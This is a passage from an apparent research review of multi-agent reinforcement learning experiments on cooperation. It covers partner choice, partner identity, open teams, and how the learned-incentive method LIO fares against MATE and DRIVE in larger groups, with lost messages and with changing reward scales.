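| Always cooperate | $\dfrac{0.2}{1-\gamma}$ | 20 | 0.25 |
| Alternate, defecting first | $\dfrac{0.3-0.3\gamma}{1-\gamma^2}$ | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Always defect | $0.3-\dfrac{0.2\gamma}{1-\gamma}$ | −19.5 | 0.25 |

The three strategies tie at $\gamma = 0.2$ because each defection gains 0.1 now and loses 0.5 in the next round, when the partner retaliates, and discounting reduces that loss to 0.1. When $\gamma$ is lower, defecting earns more. Son and colleagues argue that having many neighbours works like a lower discount factor, because an agent with many neighbours is less likely to face the same strategy twice in a row. Its next opponent may therefore not respond to its last move as the current one would.

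The analogy is imperfect because an agent's last move in this experiment is visible to its next opponent, whoever that is. If all the neighbours retaliated against defectors, an agent with thirty neighbours would be punished for defecting as quickly as an agent with two. The incentive to cooperate depends on how many neighbours respond to that move. By the same arithmetic, with $\gamma = 0.99$, cooperating is worthwhile as long as slightly more than 20 percent of an agent's next opponents will copy its last move. A large neighbourhood probably harms cooperation early in training, when few agents have learned to retaliate.

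The discount argument cannot explain the results on the Watts–Strogatz graphs, where the average number of neighbours stayed the same. Son and colleagues suggest that defection spreads sooner when fewer links separate any two agents. Redirecting links also makes an agent's neighbours less likely to be neighbours of one another, so shorter paths may not be the only cause.

All 300 graphs stayed fixed during training, and the agents neither incentivised nor modelled one another. The experiment therefore supports the claim that selfish learners cooperate less when they have many possible partners, but this is too narrow to establish the case against opponent modelling.

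### Letting agents choose

Partners also change when agents choose them, which can favour cooperation. Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi (2019), in *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems*, let each Q-learner see everyone's last move and choose whom to play. The chosen agent could not refuse. Agents that met at random learned to defect and kept defecting. Those that chose their partners also began by defecting, but mostly cooperated after about 15,000 episodes.

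Agents first learned to exploit cooperators by picking partners that had just cooperated and defecting against them. Cooperators still had an advantage, because others chose them more often and no game gave a negative reward. Some agents then learned tit-for-tat, which made cooperators harder to exploit, since a defector could not tell from one move whether it had picked an unconditional cooperator or an agent that would retaliate. By about 10,000 episodes, 90 percent of chosen partners had cooperated in their previous game.

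During the transition to cooperation, unconditional cooperators earned more than the tit-for-tat agents that enforced it. When a tit-for-tat agent punished a defector, the punishment went on its own record as a defection, so others were less likely to choose it in the next round. Agents that explored too little never reached cooperation, while those that explored too much reached it sooner but cooperated less.

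In *Enhancing Cooperation through Selective Interaction and Long-term Experiences in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ren and Zeng, 2024), agents on a lattice chose which of their four neighbours to play, and a game took place only if both sides agreed. The agents learned to recognise and avoid uncooperative neighbours, which left cooperators in clusters. Agents with a longer memory learned this more efficiently. A cooperator got 0 from a defector whether it played or refused, so refusing did not lower its payoff. The agents also had help from their learning reward, which compared their own payoff with what agents making the opposite move earned across the population.

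Partner choice can lead to cooperation with less information than this. In *Learning Partner Selection Rules that Sustain Cooperation*, Leung and Turrini (2024) showed agents only their current opponent's last move and let them leave for a randomly assigned replacement. Earlier models had forced agents to leave after a defection. Here the agents had to learn when to leave, and cooperation still emerged.

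None of these studies included payments. Being chosen as a partner works a little like a payment because it rewards an agent for its past conduct, but the agent that chooses gives up nothing.

### When agents know who their partner is

An LIO agent that gives rewards has to tell its recipients apart, and selfish agents might also cooperate more easily if they can tell their partners apart. Son and colleagues tested this in a second experiment, in which agents chose their partners and all 32 agents were linked to one another. They ran each setting for 200,000 rounds with 20 random seeds. Agents saw the last one, five or ten moves of each candidate. In half of the settings they also saw the candidate's number as a five-digit binary code, so that agent 13 appeared as 01101.

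When agents were not given the numbers identifying their partners, the length of the history made no significant difference to the final level of cooperation. With a one-move history, adding the numbers cut mutual cooperation to below 30 percent of games. Cooperation rose to about 40 percent early in training, fell to about 20 percent and then kept declining slowly. With histories of five or ten moves, mutual cooperation ended above 50 percent even with the numbers, and the confidence intervals overlapped with those for the settings without numbers. Identifying the partner therefore clearly reduced cooperation only when agents had little information about its past moves.

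Son and colleagues attribute the harm to a difference in how much defectors and cooperators have to learn. Few agents choose a known defector, so it plays mainly against the partner it has picked, and to profit it only needs to learn to defect against that one agent. Many agents choose a cooperator, including some exploiters. Each exploiter has its own number, so the cooperator has to learn to retaliate against each one separately, and in this game it loses 0.3 every time it is exploited. Without the numbers, it could learn a single rule for all of them, such as defecting against any agent that defected last time.

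Longer histories help because an agent can base its moves on what its partner has done, but they also help defectors find easy victims. Unconditional cooperators have records of almost nothing but cooperation, while agents that retaliate have some defections on theirs. A defector that sees ten moves can tell the two apart, and when a victim starts to retaliate, it can move on to another. Without the numbers, cooperation peaked at around 100,000 rounds with the longer histories, compared with about 50,000 with a single move.

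How agents use a partner's identity may matter more than whether they know it. Anastassacos and colleagues gave each candidate a fixed place in the input of the network that chose partners, so that network could tell candidates apart. The network that chose moves could not tell them apart, and cooperation emerged. Son and colleagues gave the numbers to both networks. The two designs differ in other ways too, but the comparison suggests that the trouble starts when agents learn a separate way of treating each partner. LIO's incentive function has one output per recipient, so it learns this kind of separate treatment. Whether payers would suffer in the same way is untested, and they have at least one advantage over Son's cooperators because they can reward good conduct as well as retaliate.

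The informed agents of Weis and colleagues also ended in mutual defection, but for a different reason. They never learned to adapt to a partner during an episode. Those pairs stayed together for 100 rounds, so knowing a partner's identity can hinder cooperation even when partners don't change quickly.

### Learning only from one's own encounters

Most of the partner-choice experiments made past moves public. An agent that models its partners from its own experience has less information. In *Learning to Cooperate with Minimal Observability*, Leung, Turrini and colleagues (2026) let each agent remember only the last move that each of the others had made against it. The agent used this record both to choose partners and to decide how to treat them.

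| What agents could learn from | Population | Mutual cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Own encounters, with only the choosing agent learning about partner choice | 30 | Below 20 percent |
| Own encounters, with both agents learning about partner choice | 30 | Above 40 percent |
| The same, plus one random observer per game | 30 | Above 90 percent |
| The same, plus one random observer per game | 50 | About 85 percent |
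| The same, plus two random observers per game | 50 | Above 90 percent |

An observer remembers the two moves it has seen but doesn't share them or assign a score, so this is less than a reputation system. Observing also adds surprisingly little information. On average, an agent plays two games per round, one with a partner it chose and one with an agent that chose it, and observes one more. It sees two moves by others as a player and two as an observer.

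When agents had only their own records, they kept returning to partners they knew and chose an average of 1.5 different partners per episode. They learned nothing new about the rest of the population and were unprepared when a familiar partner changed its strategy. When agents could also observe others' interactions, they chose an average of 4.26 different partners. They chose some agents far more often than before, including the tit-for-tat agents, which make defection unprofitable.

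This is the best evidence so far that private experience of each partner is a poor basis for cooperation in a population that keeps learning. It doesn't rule out opponent modelling, because a record of one move is far cruder than a fitted policy. A better model might have predicted when a partner was about to change, but it would need more data about each partner, and these agents already had too little. High learning or exploration rates kept cooperation below 80 percent even with observers, mainly because more agents became unconditional cooperators, which made the population easier to exploit.

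### Teams whose members come and go

Partner models do help in ad hoc teamwork, where an agent has to work with teammates it has not trained with. Rahman and colleagues tested their graph-based method in three games whose other players came and went. In a foraging game, agents combine their strength to collect objects. In Wolfpack, at least two hunters must surround a prey. In both games, each teammate stayed for a random number of steps, left, and could later return. Its behaviour was drawn at random from a set of types. In FortAttack, the learner helps guard a fort, and players leave when an opponent shoots them.

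The learner trained in teams of up to three and then faced teams of up to five. The table gives average returns in the larger teams. All the learners received the same summaries of the other players' behaviour, but only some also predicted what those players would do next.

| Learner | Foraging | Wolfpack | FortAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph-based method, predictions used to weight action values | 2.32 | 36.36 | 14.20 |
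| Graph network, predictions added as inputs | 1.80 | 30.87 | 8.12 |
| Graph network, no predictions | 2.07 | 8.88 | 7.01 |
| Ordinary network, predictions added as inputs | 1.22 | 14.24 | −3.51 |
| Ordinary network, no predictions | 1.41 | 20.57 | −3.51 |

Adding the predictions as inputs clearly helped in only one of six comparisons, the graph network in Wolfpack. The learner did best when it used the predictions to weight its action values. That calculation is correct for a team of any size, whereas a network that receives predictions as inputs has to learn how to use them, and what it learns with three agents may fail with five. The full method also estimates values differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the partner model. Rahman and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to the value estimation.

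So changing membership alone does not make partner models useless. This setting differs from a social dilemma partly because the teammates share a goal. When a hunter predicts that a teammate will approach the prey from the left, it can approach from the right. Both benefit within the same episode, so it hardly matters if the teammate leaves afterwards. Being predictable also does not hurt the teammate, whereas in Son's experiment the agents that were easiest to recognise as cooperators were also the easiest to exploit.

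In FortAttack, the learner also modelled the attackers, whose goals opposed its own, and its returns rose as it learned how valuable it was for a defender to shoot an attacker within range. This shows that shared goals aren't the whole explanation. But the attackers, like the teammates, followed fixed policies, so the experiments don't test whether a model could predict how a payment affects a recipient that is still learning.

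Agents that share a goal may not need a purpose-built partner model. *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents* (2025) trained ordinary networks with memory on a task with a shared reward. The agents developed internal representations of their partners' abilities, although they had no prior knowledge of their partners and no training objective for modelling them.

Later work on open teams has mostly extended the theory. *Shapley Machine* (2025) describes a 2024 extension of Rahman's framework that uses cooperative game theory to justify the graph-based values and proves that Q-learning converges in open teams. *Shapley Machine* itself allows the numbers of both controlled and uncontrolled agents to vary. It uses the Shapley value, which divides a group's total return according to what each member adds, averaged over every order in which the members could have joined. *An Axiomatic Framework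 for Reinforcement Learning in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (November 2026) treats each state of the environment as a separate cooperative game. A payer could use such a division to estimate how much a recipient had contributed to the group's return, even if the group's members had just changed. But a self-interested payer would still count only the part of that return that it received itself.

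## Learned incentives in larger groups and less stable conditions

Yang and colleagues tested LIO with at most five agents, and with only two in Cleanup. They pointed out that the computation a rewarding agent needs for each update grows only in proportion to the number of recipients. Larger groups may therefore be computationally feasible, but a rewarding agent in one might still fail to learn what to reward, or might stop giving rewards.

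Several teams have since tested or criticised LIO in larger groups and harder conditions. All were presenting rival methods, so the settings they used for LIO matter as much as the scores.

### Cleanup without payments

Gemp, McKee and colleagues (2022) object in *D3C* that an LIO agent needs every other agent's policy, incentive function and return, which makes the method hard to scale up or decentralise. This objection applies to the main version of LIO. The decentralised version fits models of the policies instead, but still needs the recipients' observations and rewards.

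In one method, agents give each other shares of their rewards, so no new reward enters the game. An agent tries a random change to its shares for a few training steps. If its return falls, it adjusts the shares in the opposite direction. Agents don't need access to each other's policy parameters, but they must all broadcast their rewards.

Gemp and colleagues also ran an ordinary actor-critic learner, without incentives, on the simplified Cleanup game that Yang and colleagues used. It came close to the highest possible total reward, whereas the actor-critic learner in the LIO paper did not. The two learners differed in their details, and Gemp and colleagues used default settings without tuning. They did not run LIO because their decentralised code gave agents no access to one another's policies. Instead, they suggest comparing their final scores with the published LIO curves, which also approach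 the maximum.

LIO did not fail in this version, but apples regrow so quickly that the game may be too easy to show that payments are necessary. In the full five-player Cleanup, the same ordinary learner did fall behind, and sharing rewards raised both the group's total and the individual returns over ten runs. The full game is therefore a better test of incentives, but Gemp and colleagues have no LIO results for it.

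### Paying as a social dilemma of its own

Dong, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, ran LIO in larger groups, using its developers' code and five random seeds. LIO agents learned to cooperate within two million steps in Cleanup with three agents, but the method was less effective in Cleanup with five and ten agents and in Harvest with ten.

They also report that cooperation under learned incentives tends to rise and fall during training instead of settling. They attribute this to a second-order social dilemma, because the harvesters benefit from the extra apples whether or not they reward the cleaners. Fewer and fewer harvesters reward them, and eventually the cleaners stop cleaning.

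Dong and colleagues analyse this in a one-step game with ten agents. A contributor pays 1 to add 3 to a pot, which all participants share equally. A defector takes its share without contributing, and an agent that stays out receives 1. Without incentives, defectors replace contributors, and agents that stay out then replace defectors.

The next version adds punishers, which contribute and also pay to fine defectors. Each punisher pays 0.035 per defector, and each defector loses 0.2 per punisher. If everyone takes part, a contributor gets back 0.3 of the 1 it pays, so defecting gains 0.7. Four punishers among the other nine agents are enough to make defecting unprofitable. But an agent that contributes without punishing gets the same protection for free. If $V^i$ is agent $i$'s expected payoff, and $\theta^{i,P}$ and $\theta^{i,C}$ are its probabilities of punishing and of only contributing,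 then

$$\frac{\partial V^i}{\partial \theta^{i,P}} - \frac{\partial V^i}{\partial \theta^{i,C}} = -\frac{k}{n}\sum_{j \neq i}\theta^{j,D}$$

Here $k = 0.35$ sets how much payoff an agent gives up to punish, $n$ is the number of agents, and $\theta^{j,D}$ is the probability that agent $j$ defects. The difference is negative as long as anyone might defect. Agents therefore drift from punishing to contributing without punishing, until so few punishers remain that defecting becomes advantageous again. In the calculations, this happened from every starting mix of strategies.

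As a remedy, Dong and colleagues propose homophily, the tendency of similar individuals to associate with one another. Punishers and plain contributors both contribute to the pot, so the method pushes them to punish in the same way too. In the one-step game, agents using the rarer of the two strategies switch to the more common one with probability 0.2. Cooperation then survives if enough agents already punish. As the switching probability rises, the share of starting mixes that lead to cooperation grows, but only to about 0.4. The rule can also make things worse when plain contributors outnumber punishers, because it turns punishers into plain contributors, who free-ride on others' punishment.

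For Cleanup and Harvest, Dong and colleagues give each agent two value functions, one for its moves and one for its incentives. The agent gives each recipient a reward, a fine or nothing, and each unit of incentive reduces its own reward by 0.1. A clustering algorithm groups agents by how much they have recently cleaned or harvested, and an extra training term makes agents in the same cluster give the same incentives. Cooperation became stable after about five million steps. In Cleanup with five agents, three ended up harvesting and rewarding the two that cleaned. Without the extra term, the method did worse than LIO in Cleanup with five and ten agents.

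Like MATE's protocol, this remedy imposes a rule that a self-interested owner would have reason to remove.

### Does the second dilemma explain LIO's difficulties?

The analysis fits LIO only loosely, because LIO agents bear almost no cost for the incentives they give. LIO's cost weight in Cleanup was a thousandth of the weight Dong and colleagues used, so free-riding saves an agent very little. When Dong and colleagues raised the weight to 0.1 in LIO's implementation, LIO did poorly even with three agents. The second dilemma may therefore matter most for a version of LIO in which giving incentives has a substantial cost.

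LIO's payers also look ahead to what recipients will learn, whereas the formula above compares only immediate payoffs. In an appendix, Dong and colleagues work out the case of a payer that looks one learning step ahead, in a game where nobody can stay out. They find that punishing may or may not pay, depending on how fast the others learn. If we leave out a smaller term, their result implies that an agent gains by punishing more when

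$$\frac{b\,p\,\beta}{n} > k\,(1-q)$$

Here $b = 3$ is what a contribution adds to the pot, $p = 2$ sets the size of the fine, $\beta$ is the others' learning rate, and $q$ is their average probability of contributing after the update. The left side shrinks as the group grows because the punisher receives only one $n$th of what a reformed defector adds. With $\beta = 0.1$, punishing pays under these conditions:

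| Agents | How often the others must already contribute |
|---|---|
| 5 | More than 66 percent of the time |
| 10 | More than 83 percent |
| 20 | More than 91 percent |

By this calculation, looking ahead gives an agent a reason to incentivise others, but in a large group only when most of them already cooperate. Fines also cost less to impose as defection disappears. LIO's agents can only give rewards, which cost more as cooperation spreads, so charging them the full cost would tempt them to stop just when cooperation had become common.

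### From two agents to twelve

Phan and colleagues compared LIO with MATE, the fixed exchange of tokens between neighbours, at several group sizes. They ran each method 20 times, except that they took LIO's Prisoner's Dilemma results from the original paper.

| Game | Agents | LIO | MATE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 2 | Among the best | Among the best |
| Coin Game | 2 | Second-highest total reward | Highest |
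| Coin Game | 4 | Second-highest total reward | Highest |
| Harvest | 6 | Level with ordinary learners | Level with ordinary learners |
| Harvest | 12 | Overtook ordinary learners, then declined | Highest and stable |

In the two-agent Coin Game, LIO's total reward ended close to LOLA's, but LIO agents took coins of their own colour less often. Phan and colleagues infer that one agent collected most of the coins and rewarded the other for staying away, an inequality that total reward does not show. The arrangement may well have been a success for the agent collecting the coins.

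In Harvest with six agents, even ordinary learners cooperated, so payments could improve little. With twelve agents, LIO learned more slowly than ordinary learners at first but eventually overtook them. Its cooperation then faded as agents began removing one another with the tagging beam to get the apples for themselves. Ordinary learners declined in the same way, but MATE did not.

MATE agents in Harvest could exchange tokens only with agents in their field of view. Phan and colleagues instead gave each LIO agent's incentive function the latest actions of all eleven other agents, and let the agent reward any of them at any distance. The set of agents it could reward therefore stayed the same even as it moved and its neighbours changed. Altmann and colleagues describe the same kind of incentive function for their later experiments.

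This access was probably less useful than it sounds, because the incentive function received the moves of agents outside the incentivising agent's view without the information needed to judge them. A step north, for example, might take the last apple of a patch or leave it alone, and the incentivising agent can't tell which without seeing the mover's surroundings. LIO therefore required communication with every agent but still had a restricted view.

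### A quarter of an apple

The size of LIO's incentives may have mattered as much as the size of the group. Phan and colleagues capped each incentive at the largest penalty in the game, which was 3 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, 2 in the Coin Game and 0.25 in Harvest. The Harvest cap presumably comes from the game's time penalty of 0.01 per step, which adds up to 0.25 over the 25 steps that a tagged agent sits out.

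An apple is worth 1, so a single agent could offer a reward of at most a quarter of an apple's value per step for leaving an apple on the tree. Yang and colleagues had set the cap at 2 in Cleanup, where apples are also worth 1. MATE's token in Harvest was 1, and when Phan and colleagues reduced it to 0.25, MATE became less efficient and less sustainable than LIO. MATE's lead with twelve agents therefore depended on the size of its token, and the comparison includes no LIO group that could give equally large rewards.

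Even with equal caps, the two methods would differ in how much reward payments can add to the game. An LIO recipient receives the sum of the others' payments, which could reach 2.75 per step in a group of twelve, whereas a MATE agent gains at most two tokens however many neighbours it has. The total reward that payments can add therefore grows with the square of the group size in LIO, but only in proportion to it in MATE.

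Phan and colleagues tuned the shared settings, such as the number of training episodes and network size, on LIO and ordinary learners in the two-agent Coin Game and six-agent Harvest, then used the same values for MATE. They therefore do not seem to have neglected LIO when choosing these settings, although they did not tune them again for the larger groups.

### Lost messages and a member that breaks the rules

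Phan and colleagues also made communication unreliable. Each attempt to send or receive a message failed with a set probability of up to 0.8. A MATE token arrives only if it is both sent and received successfully. The reply must also be sent and received, so a full exchange needs four successes in a row. With a failure rate of 0.4, 36 percent of tokens arrive and 13 percent complete the round trip.

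In the four-agent Coin Game, both methods got worse as more messages failed but still did better than ordinary learners. At least half the coins MATE agents took were their own colour, compared with 30 to 40 percent for LIO. At a failure rate of 0.8, LIO's total reward fell below that of agents moving at random. In Harvest with twelve agents, MATE's performance barely changed up to a failure rate of 0.4 but dropped sharply at 0.8. Much lower failure rates were enough to make LIO agents somewhat less cooperative. Phan and colleagues attribute this to LIO's reliance on communication with the whole group.

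Another possible reason is how each method's formula combines what an agent receives. MATE uses only the largest token and the lowest answer, so one message that gets through can have the same effect as ten. LIO adds up the payments, so if 64 percent of them are lost, the recipient's incentive shrinks by about 64 percent on average.

Lost messages are only a weak substitute for changing partners. An agent whose message fails is still in the game, and its next message may get through. Even if it doesn't, the agents that reward it can still benefit from what it has learned.

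Phan and colleagues also compared the four-agent MATE groups in which one member broke the protocol with an LIO group in which everyone behaved normally. The MATE group earned slightly more total reward than the LIO group when the deviating agent only ignored the answers to its tokens. When that agent sent no tokens, the MATE group earned less than the LIO group, although its members still took their own coins more often. MATE's advantage in total reward therefore depends on nearly everyone following the protocol. The comparison did not include an LIO group with a deviating member, though Nikkhoo and colleagues had already shown that one member can disrupt an LIO group.

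### Rewards that change scale

Altmann and colleagues compared LIO with DRIVE, in which agents exchange differences in reward instead of fixed tokens. They ran each method 20 times for 4,000 epochs of ten episodes each, in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Coin Game with two and four agents, and Harvest with twelve. With stable rewards, LIO agents cooperated well in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but DRIVE and MATE agents cooperated most in the other games.

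They then multiplied everyone's extrinsic reward by a factor that changed during training. This leaves the dilemma intact but changes how much reward an agent must give to make another cooperate. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs from 0 to −3, defecting gains an agent 1, so if all payoffs are multiplied by $c$, the reward for cooperating must exceed the reward for defecting by more than $c$. LIO capped the rewards an agent could give in this game at 3.

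| Change | Factor $c$ over 4,000 epochs | Is a payment of 3 enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Linear increase | Rises from 1 to 5 | Until about epoch 2,000 |
| Stepwise increase | Starts at 10, then rises by 1 every 1,000 epochs | Never |
| Exponential decay | Falls from 1 to 0.02 | Always |
| Damped wave | Starts at 1 and falls to 0 three times, with lower peaks in between | Always, except that at 0 there is no dilemma left |

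LIO's cooperation withstood all four changes in the four-agent Coin Game but deteriorated significantly in the other games. MATE held up only in Harvest with the linear increase. DRIVE was largely unaffected, apart from brief dips during the damped wave.

In a short version of the paper from May 2026, Altmann and colleagues attribute LIO's trouble to the cap on its incentives. Unlike a fixed token, LIO can learn to give larger incentives as rewards grow, but only up to that cap. Rescaling the returns to a standard size before each update does not help, because it shrinks the extrinsic reward and the incentives by the same factor, so an incentive that was too small relative to the gain from defecting remains too small.

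The cap cannot be the whole explanation, because LIO was especially sensitive to the damped wave, during which extrinsic rewards never exceeded their original size. A likely cause is that incentives become too large relative to extrinsic rewards. When the factor is close to zero, a recipient learns almost entirely from incentives, while its behaviour barely affects the giver's extrinsic return. The giver then has little information about which actions are worth rewarding, and any mistakes in its incentive function strongly affect the recipient. Both agents may have a lot to relearn by the time extrinsic rewards recover.

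LIO's success in the four-agent Coin Game is also hard to explain through the cap. Three agents can together offer a fourth up to 6 per step, which is more than an agent gains by taking another's coin during the linear increase. But in the stepwise test that gain is at least 10 from the start. LIO may have had less cooperation to lose. In the four-agent tests by Phan and colleagues, LIO agents took their own coins only slightly more often than the 25 percent expected from random movement. If they cooperated as little here, a flat curve would reflect weak cooperation throughout rather than robustness.

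### Separating the causes

Most of these experiments changed several things at once. The table lists the closest available comparison for each possible cause of LIO's difficulties.

| Possible cause | Closest comparison | What else changed |
|---|---|---|
| Group size | Harvest with 6 and 12 agents | Half as many apples per agent |
| Group size | Coin Game with 2 and 4 agents | Agents could no longer tell whose coin they were taking |
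| Group size | Cleanup with 3 and 5 agents | Map, field of view, episode length, and how fast apples and waste appear |
| Group size | Cleanup with 5 and 10 agents | A map almost twice as long |
| Restricted view | None | |
| Reward scale | The same game with stable and changing rewards | Nothing |
| Partner turnover | None | |

Dong and colleagues' three-agent and five-agent versions of Cleanup differ in more than the number of agents. With five agents, the probability that an apple reappears drops from 0.3 to 0.05, and the map grows from 10 by 10 cells to 25 by 18. LIO's weaker results with five agents could come from the scarcer apples and longer walks as easily as from the two extra recipients.

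Only the test of reward scale kept the agents, the game and the information they received the same, so sensitivity to changing rewards is the best-supported of LIO's weaknesses, at least with the caps that Altmann and colleagues used. To isolate the effect of a restricted view, researchers could run the same twelve-agent Harvest group twice, once with the whole map visible to the incentive functions and once with only the nearby cells visible.

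None of the experiments varied turnover, as every LIO agent kept the same numbered recipients from the first episode to the last. Harvest's tagging beam came closest to removing an agent, but a tagged agent soon resumes play with the same number and policy, so what the agents that incentivise it have learned about it still applies.
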